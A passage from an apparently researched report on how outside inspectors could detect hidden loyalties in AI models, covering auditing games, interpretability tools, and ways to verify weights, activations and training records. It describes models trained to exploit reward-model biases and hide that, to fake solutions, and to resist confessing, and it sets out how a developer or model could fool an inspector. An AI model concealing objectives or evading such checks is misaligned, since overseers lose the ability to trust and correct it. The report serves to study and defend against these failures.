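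Broader training leaves much weaker traces. The lens showed little or no trace of ordinary chat training and a partial trace of training on a whole field, such as medicine. Mixing ordinary text into the narrow data also weakened the traces considerably, even at one part ordinary text to ten parts narrow data. With equal parts, the auditing agents' average grade never rose above 2, the grade for naming the general subject. Mixing also made the models absorb the false facts less well. This effect was clearest for Llama 3.2 1B and much smaller for the other two models.

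A developer that wants to hide a loyalty could mix its data in the same way, and might do so without meaning to defeat the lens, since commercial training data is already varied. A 91% success rate on narrow test models is therefore a poor guide to how often the lens would detect a deliberately hidden loyalty.

Later work complicates the objection, because careless fine-tuning can also make a tool look worse than it is. *How to train your model organism* examined 19 versions of a model with one billion parameters. The logit lens, which converts an activation directly into word scores, revealed planted quirks better in versions that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Mixing in chat data made some versions less fluent, so the paper advises against doing it indiscriminately. It recommends blending the weights of the fine-tuned model with those of the original:

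W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_fine-tuned

A smaller q makes the model more natural and the planted behaviour weaker. Tests on such models would give the states a better estimate of how their inspector would do in practice.

### A series of checkpoints

A developer that saves checkpoints throughout training can give an auditor a series of versions to compare. If a behaviour appears once and then stays, an auditor with 1,000 checkpoints can find when it appeared in about ten tests, by repeatedly halving the range of checkpoints. If the developer also recorded which data it used when, the auditor then has to search only about a thousandth of the training data for a cause.

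This requires a test that detects the behaviour. An inspector who suspects no particular behaviour could compare each checkpoint with the next and look for sudden changes. The activation difference lens suits this because it needs no training, and a stage of narrow training between two checkpoints might stand out. A loyalty trained in gradually over the whole run would produce no sudden change. The inspector may not need the checkpoint from just before the change. In *Narrow Finetuning*, the agent identified planted false facts about as well by comparing the final model with the base model, which had no chat training, as by comparing the final model with the chat model.

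Published examples from real training runs are scarce. Jiralerspong and Bricken mention that Anthropic used model diffing in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how evaluation-aware behaviour emerged during training. Knowing when a behaviour emerged can suggest its cause. For example, if evaluation awareness grew mainly while the model trained in artificial environments, those environments might have taught it to recognise tests.

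Training data can then confirm or refute such a guess, as it did when Anthropic traced Opus 4.6's language switching to mistranslated training examples. But the data can be misleading on its own. The cat-loving model in *Narrow Finetuning* learned its preference from lists of numbers that never mentioned cats, yet the lens ranked "cat" among its top words. A large model's data is also far too large to read in full, so an inspector would want to use the checkpoints to decide where to look.

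Outside auditors rarely see training data, and no publicly described outside audit of a frontier model seems to have used a series of checkpoints. Google DeepMind proposes comparing release candidates or successive versions, but as a tool for developers. If two states want their inspector to have this evidence, they have to agree before training starts on which checkpoints and data records each developer will keep.

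## Trials of auditors with and without inside access

Researchers can test whether inside access helps by running an auditing game, in which they plant a flaw in a model, let auditors look for it with different tools, and count how often they find it. Most games keep the auditor the same and change the tools, so they measure uplift, or how much the tools help that auditor. Testing whether access can substitute for capability also requires auditors of different strength and a target model more capable than the weaker auditor.

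### One hidden objective, several kinds of auditor

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much-studied auditing game. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku in which training on documents about an invented Oxford study had planted a flaw. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this. Four teams of people investigated the target without knowing its flaw, and three discovered the hidden objective.

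The teams' success isn't clear evidence that reading activations helps auditors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that earlier successes in this game relied crucially on access to the training data. A team that finds the Oxford documents can read a description of the flaw in them, which takes little skill at interpreting a model.

In 2025, Anthropic gave the same task to an AI agent and described the results in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. The agent could chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single investigation uncovered the objective 13% of the time, and the agents tended to fixate on their early hypotheses. Anthropic then ran many investigations in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Just four independent investigations, each with a 13% chance, would include at least one success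 43% of the time:

1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 0.43

Pooling many investigations should have produced a higher rate than this. Either the investigations tended to fail in the same way, or the pooling lost some correct findings. The gain required neither a more capable auditor nor extra access, so an old inspector that is cheap to run could use the same approach. Both rates may be too optimistic for other targets, because Anthropic also used this game to develop the agent.

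Anthropic concluded that interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to winning. But the main interpretability tool, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), may have been another way to search the data. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, and failed with one whose training data lacked the Oxford documents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed this shortcut by training an NLA and an SAE on generic text only. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it didn't know about the original game. The NLA let the auditor trace the flaw without any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. The SAE didn't reliably help in any combination. In a typical success, the auditor got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, had the NLA describe the activations behind the answer, and read in the description that this was a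 known bias of reward models.

The scoring suited the NLA. To win, an agent had to show that the target knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon. Training the target to conceal this knowledge keeps it out of the target's answers, but it may still appear in a description of the target's activations. The researchers had also added a clause to the grading rules that gave more credit for evidence from the model's internals. The NLA made no significant difference to the other measure, the number of individual biases found.

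Agents with more access sometimes did worse. Those that could search only the pretraining data often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Those that could also search the later training data mostly looked there, because they expected misalignment to come from the later stages, and they won less often. The NLA helped the agents with both kinds of data but not those with only pretraining data.

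### Fifty-six models and one auditor

*AuditBench* tests tools on a much wider range of targets. Each target is a copy of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it or with 40,000 documents that described it. They also trained the models not to confess, using two methods. The milder method used only examples of models keeping the secret, while the harsher one, KTO, also used confessions as examples of what to avoid. Together, the combinations of behaviour, planting method and secrecy training give 56 models.

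The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and most versions had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses at the behaviour and succeeded if another model judged any of them correct. The agent investigated each target 16 times with each tool, for 896 investigations per tool.

| Extra tool | Success over all 56 models |
|---|---|
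| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Text completion, in bulk | 58.0% |
| Simulated user messages, in bulk | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers, in bulk | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the agent gives the target raw text to continue, without the chat format. With simulated user messages, the target writes what a user might say. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's answer. None of these techniques helped when the agent had to write every prompt itself. Results improved with the bulk versions, in which a helper wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time, ran them and returned the results. The helper was another copy of Haiku 4.5, so the improvement came from a better procedure rather than a more capable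 model.

These techniques don't require access to the weights, but they do require more control over the prompt than ordinary chat allows. An inspector would have to negotiate for that control, though a developer would probably grant it more readily than access to the weights.

Text completion worked best on the models trained on documents, where it found 86.6% of the behaviours after the milder secrecy training and 82.6% after KTO. A model trained on 40,000 descriptions of its own behaviour may well produce another when asked to continue a text. If a flaw arose by accident, the training data would not contain such descriptions, so the 58% average may overstate how well bulk questioning finds such flaws.

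The white-box tools were an SAE, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. On the easiest targets, the document-trained models with milder secrecy training, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On conversation-trained models with the same secrecy training, success stayed at about 34%. After KTO, the white-box tools lowered success by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 on conversation-trained ones. Black-box tools also performed poorly on the hardest group, the conversation-trained models with KTO, where no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points and nine of the twelve did worse.

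This is discouraging for an inspector facing deliberate concealment, since the white-box tools did worst on the models trained hardest not to reveal information. But the researchers don't know which kind of training best matches how hard future models will be to audit. They also tested each tool separately, so the results don't show what an inspector could do with all of them.

Results varied widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. One of the easiest targets to question was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 attempts by chat alone, in 8 with the SAE, in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two bulk techniques. No white-box tool helped expose the model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When the agent had this model simulate its users, some said they worked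 at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff of different AI companies and found the favouritism.

### Good evidence, wrong conclusion

*AuditBench* found that tools that produce good evidence often fail to make the agent using them more successful, and calls this the tool-to-agent gap. It assessed the evidence by testing the tools without an agent. In one such test, a judge that knew the planted behaviour read a tool's output and decided whether it pointed to that behaviour.

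One cause was that agents underused the tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. As a result, the agent found only about 15% of the document-trained behaviours that the bulk version reliably revealed. The blog post accompanying *AuditBench* adds that agents often used a productive tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation.

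Misleading output was another cause. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and the agents wasted effort on these confessions. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target roughly a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviours.

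The agents sometimes missed the right hypothesis even when they had relevant evidence. For the model that fakes solutions to programming problems, the SAE output included a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked whether the model was writing the expected answers into its programs. Another target became much more peppy as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described the growing enthusiasm, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

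The judge had a much easier task than the agents, because it only had to recognise evidence for a known behaviour, while they had to guess an unknown one. Static tests, which do not involve an agent, are therefore weak evidence of how useful a tool would be to an inspector. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński et al., 2025) used static tests to compare black-box and white-box methods, so its comparison leaves out the step at which the *AuditBench* agents failed.

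An auditor weaker than Haiku 4.5 would probably fail even more often to draw the right conclusion from the evidence. The bulk techniques reduced such failures by leaving the auditor fewer decisions to make, such as how many prompts to try and how much to vary them. Researchers could do the same for white-box tools. For example, software could turn every suspicious SAE feature into 50 test questions and show the auditor only those on which the target behaved unlike an ordinary model.

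### Predicting a model that explains itself badly

The elicitation confounder could affect *AuditBench*'s results because its agents chose their own questions. Zhong and colleagues designed *Pando* to remove this confounder. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by hidden rules. Each case lists ten facts, and the rule depends on one to four of them. The auditor sees ten cases with the model's decisions, sometimes with a tool's output on the same cases, and must predict the decisions in 90 others. GPT-5.1 works out a rule from this evidence, and GPT-4.1 applies it.

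The columns below separate the models by how the researchers had trained them to explain their decisions.

| Evidence besides the ten decisions | No explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
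| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about two points. Gradients and relevance patching, a related method, helped in all three settings. But asking the model for its reasons worked better than any tool when its answers were truthful. Auditors have to prepare for explanations that are missing or false, and inside access helped most in those cases.

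Most of the other tools seem to have shown what the model was reading rather than what it was using. Zhong and colleagues checked what determined the importance score each tool gave a fact. Whether the fact was part of the hidden rule explained about 56% of the variation in scores from relevance patching and about 2% in scores from the logit lens, which depended far more on which fact was being scored.

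When the model gave no explanation, relevance patching, a tool for identifying the relevant facts, raised the auditor's score for naming them from 62% to 78%. Accuracy rose by less than five points, because the auditor also had to find the thresholds, such as the price above which the model won't buy. For rules with four facts, every method scored between 57% and 61%.

A simple program with no inside access did about as well as GPT-5.1 with ordinary gradients. It searched for decision trees that fitted the ten decisions and took a vote among them, averaging 76–79% across the three settings. The program was built on the correct assumption that the rule was a decision tree, which in this experiment helped about as much as access to gradients. An auditor looking for an unknown flaw would rarely know its form in advance.

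Extra questions also reduced the value of access. When explanations were missing or false and the auditor had only three decisions to learn from, relevance patching put it about ten points ahead of an auditor without a tool. The lead shrank as the number of decisions grew to 50. An auditor that can question its target thousands of times might therefore gain less from access than these figures suggest, at least for behaviour that ordinary questions can trigger.

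Careless fine-tuning may also have made some of these tools look worse than they are. *How to train your model organism* found that the *Pando* models had become worse at ordinary conversation. When its researchers retrained 80 of them by another method, the logit lens improved most on the models that regained the most general ability. *AuditBench* reports that a mistake in its KTO data taught some models to write the user's replies as well as their own. Its researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

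### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, avoided planted flaws and studied odd behaviour that ordinary models already show. They collected it as follows:

1. They ran a target model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and collected 30 responses to each.
2. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looked for unexpected behaviour in the responses.
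3. An agent edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour occurred after each edit.
4. A judge checked how well the results supported the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B described a short piece of code that picks a random number. The code named its two inputs "max" and "min", although it didn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma gave the wrong range in 1 of 30.

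In the test, a predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and one of these proposed edits, then estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. In the true cases, the edit had changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and in the false cases by at most 15. The false cases were hard to dismiss because the investigating agent had thought each of them worth testing.

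The predictor could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. None of these tools improved its predictions over those it made from the conversation alone, for either Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night tuning the prompts and settings for each tool, but the tools still didn't help.

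The tools changed the predictor's answers, but the improvements were offset by cases where a tool missed the cause or pointed to the wrong one. The descriptions usually mentioned the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The NLA's output stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictor change the prompt or the activations, because it could then have run the experiment it was supposed to predict. A real inspector with white-box access could make those changes and run the experiment. Their result is therefore evidence against reading activations for this purpose, but not against white-box access in general.

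The result has different implications for a weaker auditor depending on its cause. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would do with a different prompt. If so, an auditor of any strength would gain little from reading them. Alternatively, Opus 4.8 may have inferred from the conversation most of what the tools could have shown. In that case, a weaker auditor might benefit from the tools, unless it was also worse at connecting the clues.

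### Who was stronger than whom

The auditor was more capable than the model it audited in nearly all of these trials. The last column is a judgement of general ability, based on the models' size and age.

| Trial | Target | Auditor | Compared with | Result | More capable side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Version of Claude 3.5 Haiku | Four teams of people | Each other | Three teams succeeded | Auditor, probably |
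| Anthropic | Same model | AI agent | One investigation against many | 13%, or 42% when pooled | Auditor, probably |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Same model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Same agent without an NLA | More wins without training data or with all of it | Auditor |
| *AuditBench* | Versions of Llama 3.3 70B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Chat only | White-box tools: from +6.7 to −3.8 points | Auditor |
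| Zhong and colleagues | Versions of Gemma-2-2B | GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 | Ten decisions only | Gradient methods: about +3 to +6 points; others: almost nothing | Auditor, by far |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-27B | Claude Opus 4.8 | Conversation only | No gain | Auditor, by far |

The blue team in the sandbagging game wasn't outmatched either. These trials can all show whether a tool helps a strong auditor, but not how much it would help an auditor that can't follow what the target is doing.

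This most limits what the negative results can show. GPT-5.1 is far more capable than a model with two billion parameters and could work out many of the simpler rules from ten decisions, so a tool had little room to improve on that. The positive results are also uncertain evidence, because Sonnet 4.6 immediately recognized what a "known reward model bias" was and why it mattered, while an older inspector might miss the importance of the same words.

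One experiment described earlier did compare auditors of different capability. The activation difference lens helped a weaker model even more than it helped GPT-5, but the weaker model was still far more capable than the models it audited.

### A small model reading its own activations

Bazzani and Mossing provide a closer comparison, although they were studying NLAs rather than substitution. They asked Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, to identify the age group of a blog post's author from three options and the native language of an English essay's author from nine. It also had to place prose written between 1700 and 1920 in one of three periods. The researchers had removed texts that stated or directly implied the answer.

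Qwen3-8B answered each question once from the text and once from an NLA's descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations at four to eight random points in the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the questions. Its activations therefore contained information about the text's author that it couldn't report when asked directly.

When both models answered the questions from the text alone, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B. Bazzani and Mossing conclude that this leaves less room for an NLA to reveal more to a model as capable as Opus.

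Inside access gave the weak model an uplift, but a far more capable outsider could get much of the same information by reading carefully. The comparison is suitable for testing substitution because it includes both a weak reader with inside access and a strong reader without it, though it provides only partial evidence.

Qwen3-8B was reading its own activations, so the reader and the target were equally capable. An old inspector would have to interpret descriptions of a newer model's activations, and those descriptions might refer to unfamiliar techniques or ideas. Opus 4.8 was far more capable than the target. The two states would want to know how their inspector compares with an outside auditor about as capable as the target.

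The questions also concerned a text's author, so an outsider with the text had all the evidence it needed to try to answer them. Nobody had trained Qwen3-8B to hide what it knew about authors. A hidden loyalty, however, is a fact about the target model, which may be concealing it, and an outsider can't discover it by reading the user's prompt more carefully. The comparison could therefore understate the value of access.

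Other features of the experiment may have favoured access. The researchers chose attributes that a model probably represents but hasn't learned to report, so a gap between the results with and without access was likely. The NLA had also received a lot of extra training, which began with descriptions written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of the improvement might come from that training rather than from the activations. Giving a copy of Qwen3-8B similar training on the text alone could test this.

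### An experiment that would test substitution

A direct test would give two auditors the same targets, with and without inside access. One auditor would be about as capable as the targets and the other clearly weaker. Suppose the trial produced these success rates:

| Auditor | Questions only | Questions and inside access |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 45% |
| As capable as the target | 40% | 70% |

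Substitution depends on the diagonal from the top right to the bottom left:

S(weak, inside) − S(strong, outside) = 45% − 40% = 5 points

In this example, access substituted for capability even though it helped the strong auditor more (by 30 points, compared with 25 for the weak auditor). To test for substitution, a trial must include at least a weak auditor with access and a strong auditor without it. Adding the other two combinations shows how large the capability gap is without access, and whether access narrows or widens it.

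The *AuditBench* models would be a convenient starting point. The original Llama 3.3 70B could serve as the strong auditor, since it is about as capable as the targets made from it, and a related eight-billion-parameter model could serve as the weak one. The researchers have released the targets and the software that runs the agent, so the main change would be to replace Haiku 4.5 with these models.

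A very weak model might fail because it can't operate the tools, and the trial would then measure its skill as an agent instead of its judgement. Researchers could avoid this by having ordinary software run a fixed sequence of tests and asking the auditor only to interpret the results. They would also have to control the help auditors receive from other models. In *AuditBench*, for example, Haiku 4.5 filtered the SAE's output before the agent saw it. If a strong model did this for the weak auditor during the trial, the trial would test both models. Help prepared in advance, such as labels written by experts from both states, is acceptable if the inspector's principals could prepare it too.

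The choice of flaws matters as much as the choice of auditors. An eight-billion-parameter model can probably recognise flattery as well as a much larger one can, so testing for flattery would reveal little about the capability gap. In another, more suitable *AuditBench* behaviour, the target is asked to write a reward function for training another AI and adds a weakness that lets the trained system collect reward without doing its task. An auditor needs some expertise to spot this weakness in the code. A good trial would include many such flaws, along with honest models to measure false accusations. The *AuditBench* agent makes ten guesses and succeeds if any is correct, but an inspector that made ten accusations against every model would be useless to a treaty.

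It would also need many separate targets. With 896 independent runs in each cell and success rates near 50%, chance would shift the difference between two cells by at most about 5 points in 95% of trials. But runs on the same target tend to succeed or fail together. If the difference between the two auditors varied from target to target with a standard deviation of 40 points, the margin with 56 targets would be

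1.96 × 40 / √56 ≈ 10 points

Halving this margin would take about 224 targets. More runs on the same 56 would hardly reduce it.

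## Getting access that is genuine and complete

A developer that wants its model to pass could give the inspector the weights of a different, harmless model. The inspector's tools would work correctly and find nothing. A weak inspector probably couldn't tell from the evidence alone that it came from the wrong model.

*White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) shows that an auditor may not notice when its evidence is irrelevant. The auditor, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, wrote reports on 60 passages of AI policy. With each passage it received evidence from inside a smaller model that had read the same passage, such as the labels of active SAE features. In one condition, Yoo secretly replaced this evidence with evidence from another passage. The auditor cited the irrelevant evidence almost as often as the genuine evidence (9.65 entries per report, compared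 with 10.13). Reviewers judged that 39 of the 60 reports were mostly right about the policy but badly misused the evidence, and only 3 of those 39 contained a warning that the evidence was weak.

The auditor got the policy right because it could read the passage. An inspector looking for a hidden loyalty has no such text. Qwen is a small model and was interpreting documents rather than investigating a model, so these rates may not apply to a better inspector. Even so, the two states would be unwise to rely on their inspector to spot false evidence, and should check the evidence's source before the inspector interprets it.

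### Whether the weights are the ones in use

The developer can start by publishing a fingerprint of the weights, which cryptographers call a commitment:

c = H(r ‖ W)

W is the file of weights, r is a random number the developer keeps secret until the inspection, and ‖ joins the two end to end. H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing one weight produces a completely different fingerprint c, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same fingerprint. A rival state can hold c for years without learning anything useful about the weights. At the inspection, a computer that both sides trust recalculates c from the file. This technology is mature and cheap, even for very large models.

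A commitment proves that the file hasn't changed since the developer published c, but the developer could still be serving its customers a different model. To check this, the developer can log every answer along with the prompt and the random numbers used to choose each token. The inspector later picks some of the logged answers and reruns them on the committed weights. If a share q of the answers came from another model, a random sample of n answers includes at least one of them with probability

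1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the other model wrote 1% of the answers, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of its answers. The inspector needs a sample of about 30,000 for the same chance if it wrote only one in 10,000.

Reruns rarely match exactly, because different chips round numbers differently and a tiny difference in the token scores can change a word and everything after it. The inspector therefore has to compare the scores and allow some tolerance, which might let a slightly altered model pass. The method also depends on an accurate log, which an inspector could test by posing as an ordinary customer and later checking that its own conversations appear there. The method requires no new cryptography, but the developer has to build its systems to support it, and the inspector has to see some customers' conversations.

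Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid most of these problems, because a developer could use one to show that an answer came from the committed weights without revealing them. But Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, point out that the proofs take more computing resources as the computation grows, and they expect cryptographic methods to become impractical for large, unstructured tasks.

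### Whether the activations belong to the stated text

An inspector that runs its own code on the committed weights knows which text produced the activations. If the developer instead runs the code and sends back the results, it could use a different text or edit the numbers.

The inspector can check without repeating the whole calculation, because each layer's activations follow from those of the layer before:

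h_(ℓ+1) = f_ℓ(h_ℓ)

The developer first commits to the activations at every layer for the whole text. The inspector then chooses a layer at random and recalculates it on a trusted computer. If the activations are false, at least one layer's recorded output will not match the result of recalculating it from its recorded input. In a model with 80 layers, one check has at least a 1 in 80 chance of finding a mismatch. If the developer falsifies every text, 240 checks on different texts have about a 95% chance of exposing it. If the developer falsifies only one text, the inspector will probably miss it, so the inspector should recalculate every layer for any text on which its verdict depends. The trusted computer needs the weights of the layers it checks, so it must be protected against theft.

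Secure hardware could do the same job continuously. A trusted execution environment is a part of a chip that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. In a process called remote attestation, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the loaded program and weights and signs it with a secret key, and the inspector checks the signature using the manufacturer's public key.

In January 2025, Shumailov and colleagues still found such hardware inefficient and often impractical for large models. The protected areas were small, and the secure mode of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips did not keep data in memory confidential as secure processors do. Operators had to isolate the machines and switch the power off and on to clear them. Full attestation also requires the developer to disclose its deployment code, and often proprietary libraries and models. Attackers can sometimes infer secrets from side channels,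 such as how long a calculation takes. Newer chips may fix some of these faults, but a state would still have little reason to accept the signature of a chip that its rival designed.

### Whether any checkpoints are missing

A commitment to 100 checkpoints can't show that the developer didn't save 120. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training records in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which is about verifying agreements on large training runs. Adapted to an audit, it works like this:

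1. Chips in large data centres occasionally log a fingerprint of the weights they are training.
2. The developer keeps a full record of each training run, including the data, the code, the settings and the checkpoints.
3. The inspector picks some of the logged fingerprints and asks the developer to show where each belongs in the record.
4. The inspector repeats short stretches of training, to check that the recorded data leads from one checkpoint to the next.
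5. Governments keep track of who owns the chips, so that nobody can do a large run on chips that keep no log.

A hidden training run would leave fingerprints that match no training record. If the developer cut a stage out of the inspected model's record, training on the recorded data would no longer lead from the checkpoint before the gap to the one after it. This second test matters more for a hidden loyalty, because planting one may take so little computing power that it doesn't show up in the logs. The record would still have to end with the deployed weights, and training without the data used to plant the loyalty wouldn't produce them.

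Rounding differences are a bigger problem when repeating training than when rerunning answers, because training can amplify them over many steps. A developer might also invent data that seems to explain the jump. Repeating 1% of a training run takes about 1% of the original computing power, which is a lot for a frontier model. Shavit was describing a system that governments and chip makers would have to build, and the chips of the time didn't keep such logs. Even a perfect record would only show how the developer trained the model. If it includes the documents that planted the loyalty, the inspector still has to recognise them.

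Records can be incomplete even when no one is dishonest. In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. It found that changing one setting caused the system to misclassify the agents' traffic, so monitoring would probably miss much of it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

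### Whether the tools are honest

Genuine weights are little help if the inspector relies on the developer's software to read them. A program that returns activations could first remove the traces of a loyalty, and a dictionary of features or a natural language autoencoder could come with misleading labels. It is safest for the inspector to use its own code and train its own tools for interpreting activations, although a tool built from the target model may still inherit the target's faults.

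An inspector that has to use the developer's tools can test them on models with planted flaws. The two states should prepare these models in secret and mix them with the real target, so that the tools can't treat the test cases differently. But a tool that finds the flaws the states thought to plant may still hide others.

Auditors also need to check tools that aren't designed to mislead them. The outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details.

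### Inspecting weights without taking them away

Developers have good reason not to let auditors copy the weights. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per weight takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. The table compares four ways to give auditors access without giving them a copy.

| Arrangement | What keeps the weights in | White-box methods it permits | What the auditor must trust |
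|---|---|---|---|
| Interface that runs the auditor's code | The developer filters what leaves its servers | Probes, if it returns activations; fine-tuning and readers only if it also allows long jobs on a copy | The developer's servers |
| Secure room | Supervised work on company devices | Up to everything an employee can do; with read-only access, no steering or fine-tuning | The developer's devices |
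| Confidential computing | Isolated hardware that runs only agreed programs | Any method that both sides approved and the hardware can handle; training a reader is the hardest | The chip maker |
| AI inspector with restricted output | Only an agreed verdict leaves | Any method the inspector can run inside | The inspector and its surroundings |

Remote access through an interface is convenient but creates security risks. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that someone who stole an auditor's credentials might be able to copy the weights, remove safety controls or insert a backdoor. These risks are greatest for interfaces that expose activations or allow fine-tuning, the interfaces an outmatched auditor needs most.

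They therefore recommend that auditors work on the developer's premises. Other fields offer precedents. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting and get read-only access to its systems. In American patent cases, experts examine source code on the owner's computers and can't take copies. International nuclear inspectors visit agreed points in a facility, and the state's representatives may accompany them.

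Read-only access suits a bank inspector because the bank's records already exist, but it would stop an AI inspector from fine-tuning the target model. An agreement that grants access to the weights but little computing power would also keep the inspector from training a natural language autoencoder.

### An inspector that can report only a few bits

The states can let an AI inspector see everything, allow it to report only a short verdict, and then erase its memory. This is an advantage over human inspectors, who remember what they saw.

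Shumailov and colleagues propose a general version of this idea, which they call a Trusted Capable Model Environment. Their first example is two people who want to know which is richer without revealing how much they have. The two people agree on a model, a prompt, the form of the inputs (two whole numbers of limited size) and the only permitted outputs, "first" and "second". Each person enters a number, and the model answers.

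The arrangement needs three things. The model must keep no record of the data it processes. Everyone must be able to verify which model, prompt and limits are in force, and how information flows. The model must also be trustworthy and capable of the task. To illustrate the first two, the paper describes a hypothetical open model built as a physical chip. The parties X-ray the chip to compare it with the blueprints, shield it from radio signals, and erase its memory by cutting the power.

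In an inspection, the developer would supply the weights and training records, and the two states would agree on the inspector and its instructions. With four permitted verdicts, such as "nothing found", "loyalty suspected", "records incomplete" and "inspection failed", each inspection reveals at most

log₂ 4 = 2 bits

The weights in the example above contain more than a trillion bits, so no realistic number of verdicts could leak them. Smaller secrets are less safe, because a hundred inspections could reveal 200 bits, which is more than a typical encryption key contains. If one state could write the instructions alone, it might also make the verdict depend on something unrelated to loyalty, such as whether the model has more than 100 layers. Both sides therefore have to approve the instructions and limit the number of inspections.

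A bare verdict is also hard to act on, because a state told only "loyalty suspected" can't see why, and the accused developer can't respond. The inspector could show its evidence to the developer, which already owns the weights, but the other state would then have to accept the developer's account of it. Staff from both sides could instead read the evidence in a secure room, but this would reveal more.

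The developer's knowledge of the inspector is a more serious weakness. Both states have examined the inspector for years, so each has its weights. Shumailov and colleagues caution that when a model is open, attackers can efficiently search for inputs that fool it. White-box access could therefore help the developer under inspection, who could use gradients to craft training documents that make this inspector return "nothing found". Choosing the tests at random when the inspection starts would make the attack harder but wouldn't rule it out.

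The paper acknowledges that its guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, because they depend on how well a model behaves rather than on a proof, and that the required properties are so far only partly achievable. Capability is the hardest of these to achieve when the inspector is older than its target. Secrecy rules can protect the weights from a weak inspector, but they don't improve its ability to notice things.

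### What outside auditors get

Until autumn 2026, outside evaluators' black-box access was also often brief. SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to five business days of access to OpenAI's Astra but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A voluntary standard for evaluators says 20 are often necessary.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published six days later, asked that evaluators have editorial control and no other significant business with the company. Anthropic's first choice, the consulting firm Accenture, already had a partnership to sell Anthropic's AI tools to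 businesses.

The dispute in October was mainly about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters reported that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic said that this didn't describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

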